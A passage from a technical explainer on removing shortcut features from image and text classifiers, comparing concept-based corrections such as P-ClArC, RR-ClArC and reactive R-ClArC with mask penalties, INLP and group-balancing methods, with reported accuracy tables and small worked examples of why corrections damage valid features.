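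An artifact can also change the activations in directions other than h, which the penalty doesn't measure. For both reasons, low sensitivity after training is weak evidence of success. A better test is to put the artifact into test images and measure accuracy.

### The comparison by Dreyer and colleagues

Dreyer and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, using four datasets:

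- **Bone age:** 12,611 hand X-rays in five age classes, with 20% of the images in one class brightened.
- **ISIC2019:** 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. A barely visible message was in the pixels of 8% of the melanoma images (12.5% for ResNet-18).
- **ImageNet:** photographs in 1,000 classes, with a timestamp on half the images of tench, a freshwater fish. To strengthen the shortcut, they also put the timestamp on 0.1% of images from all classes and labelled those "tench".
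- **CelebA:** about 33,500 portraits in which the task was to recognize blond hair. Collars were the spurious feature, and people with blond hair seldom wore them.

For the first three, the biased test set is the test set with the artifact added to every image. For CelebA, it consists of test photographs that show collars.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning with the mask penalty of Ross and colleagues, P-ClArC, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs in every case, and P-ClArC then applied its projection to a model that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. The three ClArC methods used pattern-CAVs from the last convolutional layer. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then biased accuracy, in percent:

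| Network and method | Bone age | ISIC2019 | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG-16** | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Mask penalty | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
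| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| **ResNet-18** | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.1 / 46.3 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 96.8 / 58.3 |
| Mask penalty | 74.5 / 47.9 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 95.5 / 74.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.0 / 70.7 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 |
| A-ClArC | 74.8 / 57.4 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 96.1 / 62.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 71.1 / 74.2 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 66.5 / 64.0 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
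| **EfficientNet-B0** | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.2 / 44.3 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
| Mask penalty | 78.4 / 49.6 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | 65.2 / 35.1 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| A-ClArC | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.6 / 70.3 | 78.7 / 75.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, and tied with P-ClArC in the other. Averaging over the 12 combinations gives a rough summary of the changes relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

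| Method | Change in clean accuracy | Change in biased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask penalty | −0.6 | +7.1 |
| P-ClArC | −11.4 | +3.1 |
| A-ClArC | −1.7 | +11.0 |
| RR-ClArC | −1.8 | +18.7 |

RR-ClArC and A-ClArC thus lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount, but RR-ClArC raised biased accuracy much more. Some of its narrower leads could be due to chance. On the VGG-16 bone-age task, for example, it was 0.3 points ahead of P-ClArC, and each figure had a standard error of 1.2 points. Some of its lead may also come from tuning, because Dreyer and colleagues tried more than 20 values of λ for RR-ClArC, while P-ClArC and A-ClArC have no such setting.

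As expected, the mask penalty did worse when the artifact covered the whole image. It raised biased accuracy by about 4 points on average for brightness and the hidden message, and by about 10 points for timestamps and collars. RR-ClArC raised it by about 22 and 16 points, respectively.

RR-ClArC reduced sensitivity more than it reduced the effect of the artifact. For VGG-16 on ISIC2019, it cut the average absolute sensitivity along the CAV by 97%, and biased accuracy rose from 34.9% to 57.0%. But clean accuracy was still 17 points higher, and since the two test sets contain the same photographs, the hidden message was still causing many errors. For EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, the sensitivity fell to almost zero, but the share of relevance that LRP assigned to collars fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. The CAV probably captured only part of how that network used collars.

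### Where projection collapsed

P-ClArC's average combines very different results. The method changed clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points in eight of the 12 combinations but reduced it by 13 to 65 points in the other four. The worst case was EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC2019, where clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7% and biased accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%.

A likely cause is that clean images differed widely along the CAV, so projection produced activations unlike any the head was trained on.

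RR-ClArC's result on the same network and dataset supports this explanation. After the correction, the head's sensitivity along the same kind of CAV was about 2% of its original size, but clean accuracy was still 78.7%. A head that barely used the direction could therefore classify most lesions correctly. The collapse under projection probably came mostly from the head's failure to adapt, and less from the loss of information the task required.

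Later results from the same research group also favored the gradient penalty. In the medical experiments that Pahde and colleagues reported in 2025, a ResNet50 had these clean accuracies after correction:

| Artifact | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle on skin lesions | 86% | 82% |
| Timestamp on images of the digestive tract | 97% | 83% |
| Brightness in chest X-rays | 82% | 72% |

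### Did the gradient penalty reduce clean accuracy?

Dreyer and colleagues write that RR-ClArC raised biased accuracy while "not significantly hurting" performance on the clean test set. Their own standard errors allow a check of this claim. If two accuracies have standard errors of e₁ and e₂, the standard error of their difference is √(e₁² + e₂²), provided that the errors are independent. A difference of more than about twice this value is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows the five largest drops in clean accuracy under RR-ClArC:

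| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Drop | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 84.2% → 78.7% | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 96.6% → 92.0% | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-18, bone age | 75.1% → 71.1% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-18, ISIC2019 | 81.8% → 78.5% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| VGG-16, ISIC2019 | 76.2% → 74.3% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Three of these drops are more than twice their standard error, and the largest is about five times. In the other seven combinations, clean accuracy fell by at most one point. The claim therefore holds for most of the experiments but not all.

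This check is approximate. Both models in each comparison classified the same test images, so the formula usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference. But the standard errors for bone age and ISIC2019 are about the size expected from the number of test images alone, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. Leaving it out could make a single drop look more reliable than it is.

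The 5.5-point drop amounts to roughly 140 additional errors on about 2,500 test images. Nearly all of it is overcorrection, because losing the shortcut can explain very little of a drop on clean images. On those images, the model could only have used the message's absence as evidence against melanoma, and that evidence was weak because 92% of the melanoma images in the training data also lacked the message.

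Even so, a developer might accept it. The same correction raised biased accuracy by 12.7 points, so it would pay off if enough of the images in use contained the artifact. If q is the share of images with the artifact, overall accuracy changes by

12.7q − 5.5(1 − q)

points. This is positive when q is more than about 30%. For VGG-16 on the same dataset, where the correction gained 22.1 points and cost 1.9, the threshold is about 8%. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in a cancer test, and it assumes that the artifact is equally common in every class.

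Pahde and colleagues later repeated the correction with several kinds of CAV. On a VGG-16 trained to predict bone age, the penalty reduced clean accuracy from 78% to 69% with a filter-CAV from an SVM, but left it at 78% with the better-aligned pattern-CAV. The pattern-CAV still reduced clean accuracy in other cases. For a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions with a timestamp shortcut, it raised biased accuracy from 54% to 73% but lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 76%. For an EfficientNet-B0 corrected for real band-aids, it lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 84% and biased accuracy from 82% to 79%. The original network had relied little on band-aids, so there was little bias to correct.

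Overlapping groups of researchers ran all these experiments. Delzer and Bender retested the method independently in 2026, and a later section covers their study and the choice of λ.

### Training time

Reducing the penalty takes extra training time because it requires computing how the gradient changes with the weights. RR-ClArC only needs the gradient back to the CAV's layer, while the mask penalty needs it back to the pixels. On VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found that RR-ClArC increased training time by about 20% on average, and the mask penalty by about 73%.

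The 20% average comes mostly from CelebA, where RR-ClArC added 67% to training time. It added between 2% and 10% on the other three datasets. The methods differed much more on EfficientNet-B0, where training with the mask penalty took between 4 and 13 times as long as ordinary training, while RR-ClArC added at most 54%. A-ClArC took about as long as ordinary training.

### Correcting one class and sparing the others

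A timestamp is irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a tench, but digits are a core feature of a digital clock. Suppressing the timestamp direction for every class could therefore make the model worse at recognizing clocks.

To measure this, Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet pictures and identified the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG-16, these included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "web site" and "comic book". They then corrected the model and compared its accuracy on clean pictures of these classes with its accuracy on other classes.

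On VGG-16, P-ClArC and A-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on the 20 related classes. RR-ClArC had a similar effect when it penalized the scores of all classes, but accuracy on the related classes stayed about the same when it penalized only the "tench" score. The mask penalty, which was also limited to "tench", preserved accuracy on these classes.

This kind of damage barely changes overall clean accuracy. Twenty classes are 2% of ImageNet, so a 10-point loss on each would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's overall clean accuracy from 68.7% to 68.3%, and that figure alone doesn't show that the loss was concentrated in classes that depend on digits and text. A developer who knows which classes use a concept legitimately should check those classes separately.

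For ResNet-18, P-ClArC instead improved accuracy on the related classes. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the projection, which sets a fixed value along the timestamp direction. This raises the value for images that were below average, which can help the model recognize classes that use similar features.

Penalizing the gradient of only one class's score can fail, because a prediction depends on how the scores compare with each other. Even if the score for "tench" stops responding to timestamps, a timestamp can still make "tench" more likely by lowering the scores of all the other classes. The problem is most obvious with two classes. If a collar no longer affects the score for "blond" but still raises the score for "not blond", the model still relies on collars.

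The option also doesn't help when the spurious and core features belong to the same class. For example, a ruler beside a mole and the mole's ragged edge can both raise the melanoma score. If their directions overlap, a penalty on that score reduces the model's response to both.

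## Why corrections damage valid features

The directions for a ruler and for a mole's ragged edge can overlap because the network encodes them that way or because the developer estimated the ruler's direction badly. An estimation error is easier to analyze, since with a linear head a short calculation gives the amount of damage.

### A CAV that tilts towards a core feature

Let w be the weights of a linear head and h a CAV of length 1. A simple model of the gradient penalty looks for new weights w′ that stay close to the old ones but respond little to movement along h:

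minimize over w′: |w′ − w|² + λ(w′ · h)²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so w′ + λ(w′ · h)h = w. Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives (1 + λ)(w′ · h) = w · h, and substituting this back gives

w′ = w − [λ/(1 + λ)](w · h)h

With λ = 1, the correction subtracts half of the weights' component along h. As λ grows, it subtracts nearly all of that component, and the result approaches P-ClArC's projection.

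The toy bird classifier has the weights (1, 2), and the true direction of the background is (0, 1). The table shows the weights after a correction with a tilted CAV:

| Tilt of the CAV | λ | New weights (core, spurious) | Groups classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | very large | (1.00, 0.00) | 4 of 4 |
| 10° towards the core feature | very large | (0.63, −0.11) | 4 of 4 |
| 30° towards the core feature | very large | (−0.12, 0.07) | 0 of 4 |
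| 30° towards the core feature | 1 | (0.44, 1.03) | 2 of 4 |
| 10° away from the core feature | very large | (1.31, 0.23) | 4 of 4 |

A 10° tilt towards the core feature removes more than a third of the core weight. It also makes the background weight slightly negative, so water now counts a little against "waterbird". At 30° and a very large λ, the classifier gets every group wrong, although it got two right before the correction. Lowering λ to 1 avoids this reversal, but it cuts the core weight by 56% and the background weight by only 48%, so the classifier relies on the background even more, relative to the bird, than it did before the correction. At this tilt, the classifier doesn't get all four groups right at any value of λ.

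The threshold is 26.6°, where the CAV is parallel to (1, 2) and a full projection deletes both weights. The tangent of this angle is the core weight divided by the spurious weight, so a model with the weights (1, 10) would reach the threshold at only 5.7°. The more a model relies on a shortcut, the smaller the error in the CAV's direction that is enough to delete both weights.

A CAV that tilts towards a feature other than the core one does less harm. Suppose the layer has a third activation, to which the head gives zero weight, and the CAV tilts 30° towards it. With a very large λ, the weights (1, 2, 0) become (1, 0.5, −0.87). The core weight is unchanged and a quarter of the shortcut's weight remains, but the head now responds to the third activation. In a layer with hundreds of activations, random errors in a CAV probably point mostly towards such features. But when the concept correlates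 with the class, a pattern-CAV tilts systematically towards the core feature. The tilt was about 40° in the earlier Waterbirds calculation.

In real fine-tuning, unlike in this model, the task loss also affects the weights, and no explicit term ties them to their old values. With a 30° tilt and a very large λ, the penalty allows any multiple of (0.87, −0.5). Projection gives a small negative multiple, while minimizing the task loss gives a positive one, which classifies all four groups correctly. This may be one reason why the gradient penalty worked on some networks where P-ClArC collapsed. However, the ratio between the two weights stays fixed, so the background still affects the score, now in the opposite direction. With the weights (0.87, −0.5), a waterbird scores 1.37 on land but only 0.37 on water. A little noise would therefore cause the most errors on pictures where the bird matches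 its background, which are the most common.

### Why a trained probe tilts

A filter-CAV comes from a probe, a classifier trained to detect the concept in the activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use other features even when the concept's own features are enough to identify it perfectly.

A probe for a concept can use task features even if the activations divide neatly into task features and concept features, and the concept features alone can separate examples with the concept from those without it. The probe is a max-margin classifier, like an SVM, so it chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. If the task features also predict the concept for those examples, putting some weight on them increases that distance.

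Four examples are enough to see this. The first activation is the task feature, and the second is the concept feature:

| Concept | Activations | Distance from boundary, weights (0, 1) | Distance from boundary, weights (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| +1 | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 |

Both sets of weights classify the concept perfectly. The smallest distance from an example to the decision boundary is 1 for the clean weights and 1.41 for the tilted ones, so training a max-margin probe produces the tilted weights, which point 45° away from the clean ones.

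Projecting out this direction turns activations (m, c) into ((m − c)/2, (c − m)/2). A task classifier that used only m now uses (m − c)/2. This is 0 for the first and third examples, so the classifier can no longer classify them. It now also depends on c, the concept the projection was supposed to remove.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) would then train another probe and project again, which in this case deletes everything. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds cannot undo the mixing caused by the first. They also show that continued projection can shrink the activations until no information is left.

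### Removing a concept from a classifier that doesn't use it

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers. They trained each starting classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifier had no correlation to exploit. Removing only the concept should therefore leave its accuracy unchanged. They then applied INLP with data in which the concept and the task label agreed to varying degrees, and kept the classifier fixed.

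| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove | Accuracy after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% (guessing) |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words | Guessing |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% |

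On the synthetic sentences, accuracy fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger. The table's results for the three real datasets are for data in which the concept and the label were correlated.

A developer could stop INLP when task accuracy starts to drop. On the synthetic sentences, stopping then left a classifier that relied on the concept more than the original did, as the mixing argument predicts. Kumar and colleagues measured this reliance by changing a sentence's length and recording how far the predicted probability moved. When the concept and label agreed in 80% of the examples, accuracy began to drop in about the seventh round. By then, changing the length moved the probability by roughly 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

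They also examined adversarial removal, which trains the representation to be useful for the task while making a concept probe fail. The probe's accuracy is unreliable here for a different reason. If the concept and label agree in 80% of examples, a probe can be 80% accurate using only the task features, even if the concept's own features are gone. You therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether the representation still contains the concept. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal reduced the classifier's reliance on negation, but much of that reliance remained. On the other datasets it made no significant improvement, and in one test it made a classifier that hadn't relied on the concept start using it.

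Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probe will fail similarly. P-ClArC usually removes one direction per artifact, so the mixing in the first round of INLP is more relevant to it than the eventual loss of all information. The conjecture fits Pahde and colleagues' bone-age result, in which the gradient penalty reduced clean accuracy with an SVM's CAV but not with a pattern-CAV, which doesn't come from a probe.

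### Entangled directions

A correction can also do damage when the CAV is exactly right. Suppose that a bird y and a background t produce the activations

y × (0.8, 0.6) + t × (0, 1)

Changing the background changes only the second activation, so the true background direction is (0, 1). But the bird also contributes to that activation, adding 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second. If the head has the weights (0.5, 2), the bird contributes 0.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6 to the score and the background contributes 2. Projecting out (0, 1) removes the background completely, but it also reduces the bird's contribution to 0.4, a quarter of what it was. A better estimate of the direction wouldn't prevent this loss, because (0, 1) is already exact.

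Retraining the head could restore the bird's contribution to 1.6 by raising the first weight from 0.5 to 2, but any noise in the first activation would then also count four times as much.

Bareeva and colleagues tested whether clean samples have nearly the same value along the CAV, as P-ClArC assumes. They used 500 random clean images and their pattern-CAVs, computed from paired images.

Their first test used two classes of cartoon birds. They put a green box in a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so every image with a box was labelled class 1. In a ResNet18, the clean images varied considerably along the box direction, and clean birds of class 1 had especially high values. One plausible reason is that the network had learned to use both the box and the body parts of class 1 as evidence for class 1, so their directions were similar by the last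 convolutional layer.

The effect on accuracy was drastic:

| Network | Clean images, before → after P-ClArC | Images with the box, before → after P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8% → 40.1% | 12.1% → 100.0% |
| VGG16 | 98.8% → 59.9% | 27.3% → 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% → 91.6% | 6.1% → 3.0% |

The correction did not perfectly repair ResNet18's shortcut, despite the score of 100%. The test set had 100 birds of each class, and about a third of the class 0 birds had a box, which left about 67 clean birds of class 0 and 100 of class 1. A model that assigned every bird to class 0 would be right on all the images with the box and on 67 of the 167 clean images, or 40.1%. The corrected VGG16 has the scores of a model that assigned every bird to class 1.

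A second test used photographs of skin lesions, where the artifact was a bright reflection from the lamp. Some images without reflections still had high values along the reflection direction because they showed pale skin or white patches. These features may matter for the diagnosis, but projection suppresses them along with the reflections.

Bareeva and colleagues also measured the cosine between each artifact's CAV and the average direction of each class. They used an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ten classes of cartoon birds, where the artifacts were ten background objects that appeared only in class 0. Of the 100 object-class pairs, 36 had a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5, while two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.03. One object's CAV had a cosine of 0.70 with class 0 and 0.90 with class 2, in which the object never appeared. Projecting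 out all ten objects reduced clean accuracy from 86.6% to 10.7%, about the level of guessing. Ten directions are less than 1% of the dimensions in that layer, so their number can't explain the loss.

More recent work suggests that entanglement depends on the kind of shortcut. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto a background beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. It reports that the background's influence was removed slightly more completely than the other object's, and suggests that these objects interact more strongly with nearby features of the car and scene.

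### A concept that another class needs

Correcting a model with a CAV can do harm even if the CAV is perfect and orthogonal to every other concept, because a feature may be spurious for one class and valid for another. Stripes are such a feature in Bareeva and colleagues' horse detector. If P-ClArC fixes the stripe value at the level of a plain horse photograph, the head receives a zebra's activations without the stripes that would identify it.

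A developer can detect entanglement by comparing directions in the activations, but recognizing that stripes are a valid feature for zebras requires knowledge of the task. The damage also falls on particular classes. When Dreyer and colleagues projected out a timestamp direction on VGG-16, accuracy fell for digital clocks and scoreboards.

A concept can be both spurious and valid within a single class. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" and "nobody" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. But they also change what a sentence means, so "nobody is sleeping" contradicts "a man is sleeping". A model that lost all information about negation would avoid the shortcut but misclassify many sentence pairs.

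### Activations that the head has never received

Projection can also produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training, which the unchanged head may misclassify. Bareeva and colleagues illustrate this with points in three dimensions. The clean points of class 1 are centered on (0, 8, 0) and those of class 2 on (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts in class 1 move its points to around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8).

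If each CAV is the step from the clean average of class 1 to the average with that artifact, the two CAVs are (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8). Projecting out both leaves only one direction in which points can differ, and moves the average point of class 2 from (6, 1, 1) to about (5.8, 8.0, −0.7). Its second coordinate is now typical of class 1, while its first is still typical of class 2. No group of training points lies nearby, so the training data do little to constrain how a nonlinear head classifies it. In the experiment, projection moved many points of class 2 across the decision boundary of a small neural network that had learned to separate the two classes.

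Retraining the head on projected activations can help a developer find out why accuracy fell. If accuracy recovers, the valid information was still present and the old head couldn't use it. If it doesn't, projection has probably removed that information, or the layer never contained much of it.

### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

When a model uses several shortcuts, correcting one can make it rely more on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Ross and colleagues had produced the effect deliberately in 2017 by masking the corner pixels, which made their network switch to a rule about the top row.

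Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure the effect. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background matches the car type in 95% of the training images, and the object beside the car independently matches it in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

They compared methods that use labels for the background, the object or both. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, subsampling discards images until the groups are equally large, and last-layer retraining adjusts only the final layer on balanced data. The table shows how many points lower the accuracy was in each group than on images distributed like the training data (a positive number means it was higher):

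| Method and labels used | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling, background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling, object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling, both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining, background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
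| Last-layer retraining, object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Every method that used labels for one shortcut did better on that shortcut and worse on the other. This tradeoff was smallest for last-layer retraining, which of these methods most resembles a concept-level correction because it keeps the inner layers fixed. Subsampling with both labels avoided the tradeoff but reduced overall accuracy from 97.6% to 71.1%, probably because it discarded most of the training images.

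Methods that try to infer the groups without labels had the same problem. *Just Train Twice* trains a first model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, an ordinary model relied mostly on the background after one epoch, so the method reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the co-occurring object. After two epochs, the ordinary model relied on both about equally, and the method reduced reliance on the object but increased reliance on the background.

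The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. On carton pictures, the watermark raised accuracy by 30 points, and by 36 after training on images with altered textures to reduce reliance on texture. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. Many of the other increases on ImageNet were only a few percent of the original effect.

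### Losing the support of a removed shortcut

Accuracy can fall in this pattern even if the model's reliance on the remaining shortcut doesn't change. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a theory of the effect for a linear classifier whose features are independent of each other within each class. A logistic regression with unlimited data then gives a feature that agrees with the label with probability ρ a contribution of

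s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

which counts for the correct class when the feature agrees with the label and against it when it doesn't. Randomizing one shortcut in the training data reduces its contribution to zero and leaves the others as they were.

In UrbanCars, both shortcuts agree with the label 95% of the time, so each contributes ln 19 ≈ 2.9. Suppose that the core feature agrees 90% of the time and contributes ln 9 ≈ 2.2. For cars whose core feature is correct, the total support for the right answer is:

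| Group | Before | After removing the background shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 2.2 + 2.9 + 2.9 = 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Only background unusual | 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Only object unusual | 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both unusual | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.7 | −0.7 |

The classifier initially got cars with an unusual object right because the background cancelled the object's misleading influence. Without the background's influence, it gets them wrong. In general, removing a shortcut that agrees with the label changes a group from right to wrong exactly when the group's total was positive and no larger than the shortcut's contribution. The lowest total across the groups still rises, here from −3.7 to −0.7, so worst-group accuracy never falls. This matches the UrbanCars results, where every correction for one shortcut improved accuracy on cars with both an unusual background and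 an unusual object.

Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Correcting a helpful shortcut while a misleading one remained lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points. Across all groups and combinations, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes were in the predicted direction. Correcting all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%.

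The effect was smaller on images that Alavi made by pasting photographs of birds onto natural scenes, some with a watermark. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only a misleading watermark. Correcting for the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds with only a misleading background.

Some groups had misleading values only for shortcuts that the correction already covered, so correcting another shortcut was predicted not to affect them. They still lost 8.5 points, mostly when Alavi corrected the last shortcut. The cats and dogs were hard to recognize, and the last shortcut had been helping the model answer correctly when the core feature failed, so this loss is a normal result of correcting a shortcut.

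Alavi, the preprint's sole author, discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and implemented the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable. The theory also assumes that the contributions of shortcuts are additive. This assumption fitted the cat and dog pictures almost perfectly, but *MiMu* (2025) tested backgrounds and watermarks on ordinary photographs and, based on the results, assumes that performance with two shortcuts often falls between the levels seen with each one alone.

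None of these experiments used a CAV, but lost support should affect P-ClArC directly, because projection also makes one feature's contribution constant and leaves the head's other weights unchanged. The gradient penalty could cause both effects, since the head retrains on data in which the other shortcuts still predict the label. Either effect can occur without the model losing a core feature. If accuracy falls on clean images, a developer should therefore check whether those images contain a second, misleading shortcut before concluding that the correction damaged a valid feature.

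### Core features that the model barely learned

A corrected model can also perform badly because the frozen layers contained little of the core feature to begin with. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this can happen in a small network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, while a third input matches the label in almost every training example. The network learns the third input first. Once it classifies most examples confidently, training slows and the core feature stays weak.

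They show that the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. This happens even when there is roughly enough data for the network to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to be very rare. When they are more common, preliminary simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the shortcut.

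Alavi's results are consistent with this. On the cats and dogs, a network trained from scratch on the biased data reached a worst-group accuracy of 19.0% after retraining only the last layer, compared with 71.3% after retraining the whole network. On the birds, a network first trained on ImageNet reached 95.7% after retraining only the last layer, compared with 98.2% after retraining the whole network.

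## Limiting the damage of a correction

P-ClArC projects the activations of every input, including inputs that contain no artifact and benefit little from the projection. A developer who can tell which inputs need the correction can avoid the damage on the others.

### Correcting only the inputs that need it

Bareeva and colleagues call this approach reactive correction. Their reactive version of P-ClArC, R-ClArC, handles each input x as follows:

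1. Run the network as usual, and keep the activations and the predicted class.
2. Apply a condition r(x), which returns the list of artifacts to suppress for this input.
3. If the list is empty, keep the original prediction. Otherwise, project out the CAVs of the listed artifacts and run the head again.

They tested two conditions and their combination. The class condition lists an artifact if the network predicts a class associated with that artifact in the training data. The artifact condition lists an artifact if a detector finds it in the activations. The combined condition requires both.

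In the network that relies on hurdles to detect horses, a zebra's stripes might trigger the hurdle detector. The combined condition would still prevent the correction from being applied to the picture, because the network predicts "zebra" and hurdles are associated with horses.

Bareeva and colleagues also propose three more selective conditions, which they did not test:

- **Relevance:** correct only if an explanation method such as LRP finds that the artifact contributed to this prediction. A hurdle may be in the picture without affecting the answer.
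- **Prediction strategy:** assign each prediction to a cluster of predictions with similar explanations, and correct it if a person has already marked that cluster as undesirable.
- **Expert decision:** show the heatmaps and clusters to a specialist, who decides case by case.

The class condition protects classes for which the concept is a valid feature. The artifact condition confines the harm from an entangled or badly estimated CAV to inputs with the artifact. But neither condition improves the projection itself, so it does the same damage to an input that meets the condition as unconditional P-ClArC would.

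The detectors are SVMs trained on labelled examples of each artifact, so they need few labels beyond those for the CAVs. The class condition also needs a list of the classes associated with each artifact. The extra computation is small, consisting of a dot product per detector and, for some inputs, a second run through the head.

### What reactive correction preserved

Reactive correction prevented most of the loss on clean images. The table shows clean accuracy in percent for ten-class cartoon birds with ten background artifacts, all associated with class 0, and for skin lesions with real band-aids, skin markers and reflections:

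| Images and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Birds, VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Lesions, ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Lesions, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

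However, a correction that never changes a prediction also preserves clean accuracy, and this is probably close to what happened on the birds. Under P-ClArC, ResNet18 correctly classified all the images with artifacts but only 3.6% of the clean ones. A model that assigned every bird to class 0 would have about these scores. The class condition projects only images that the network already assigns to class 0. If the network assigns them to class 0 again after projection, no prediction changes and clean accuracy stays at exactly 93.3%.

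On EfficientNet-B0, projection seems to have moved every bird to a class other than 0. The combined condition confined the damage mostly to class 0 and kept clean accuracy at 83.4%, but accuracy on birds with artifacts fell from 97.0% to 1.5%.

### Whether it removed the shortcut

The two-class birds with a green box are a better test, because the box made the uncorrected networks assign class 0 birds to class 1. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the box:

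| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
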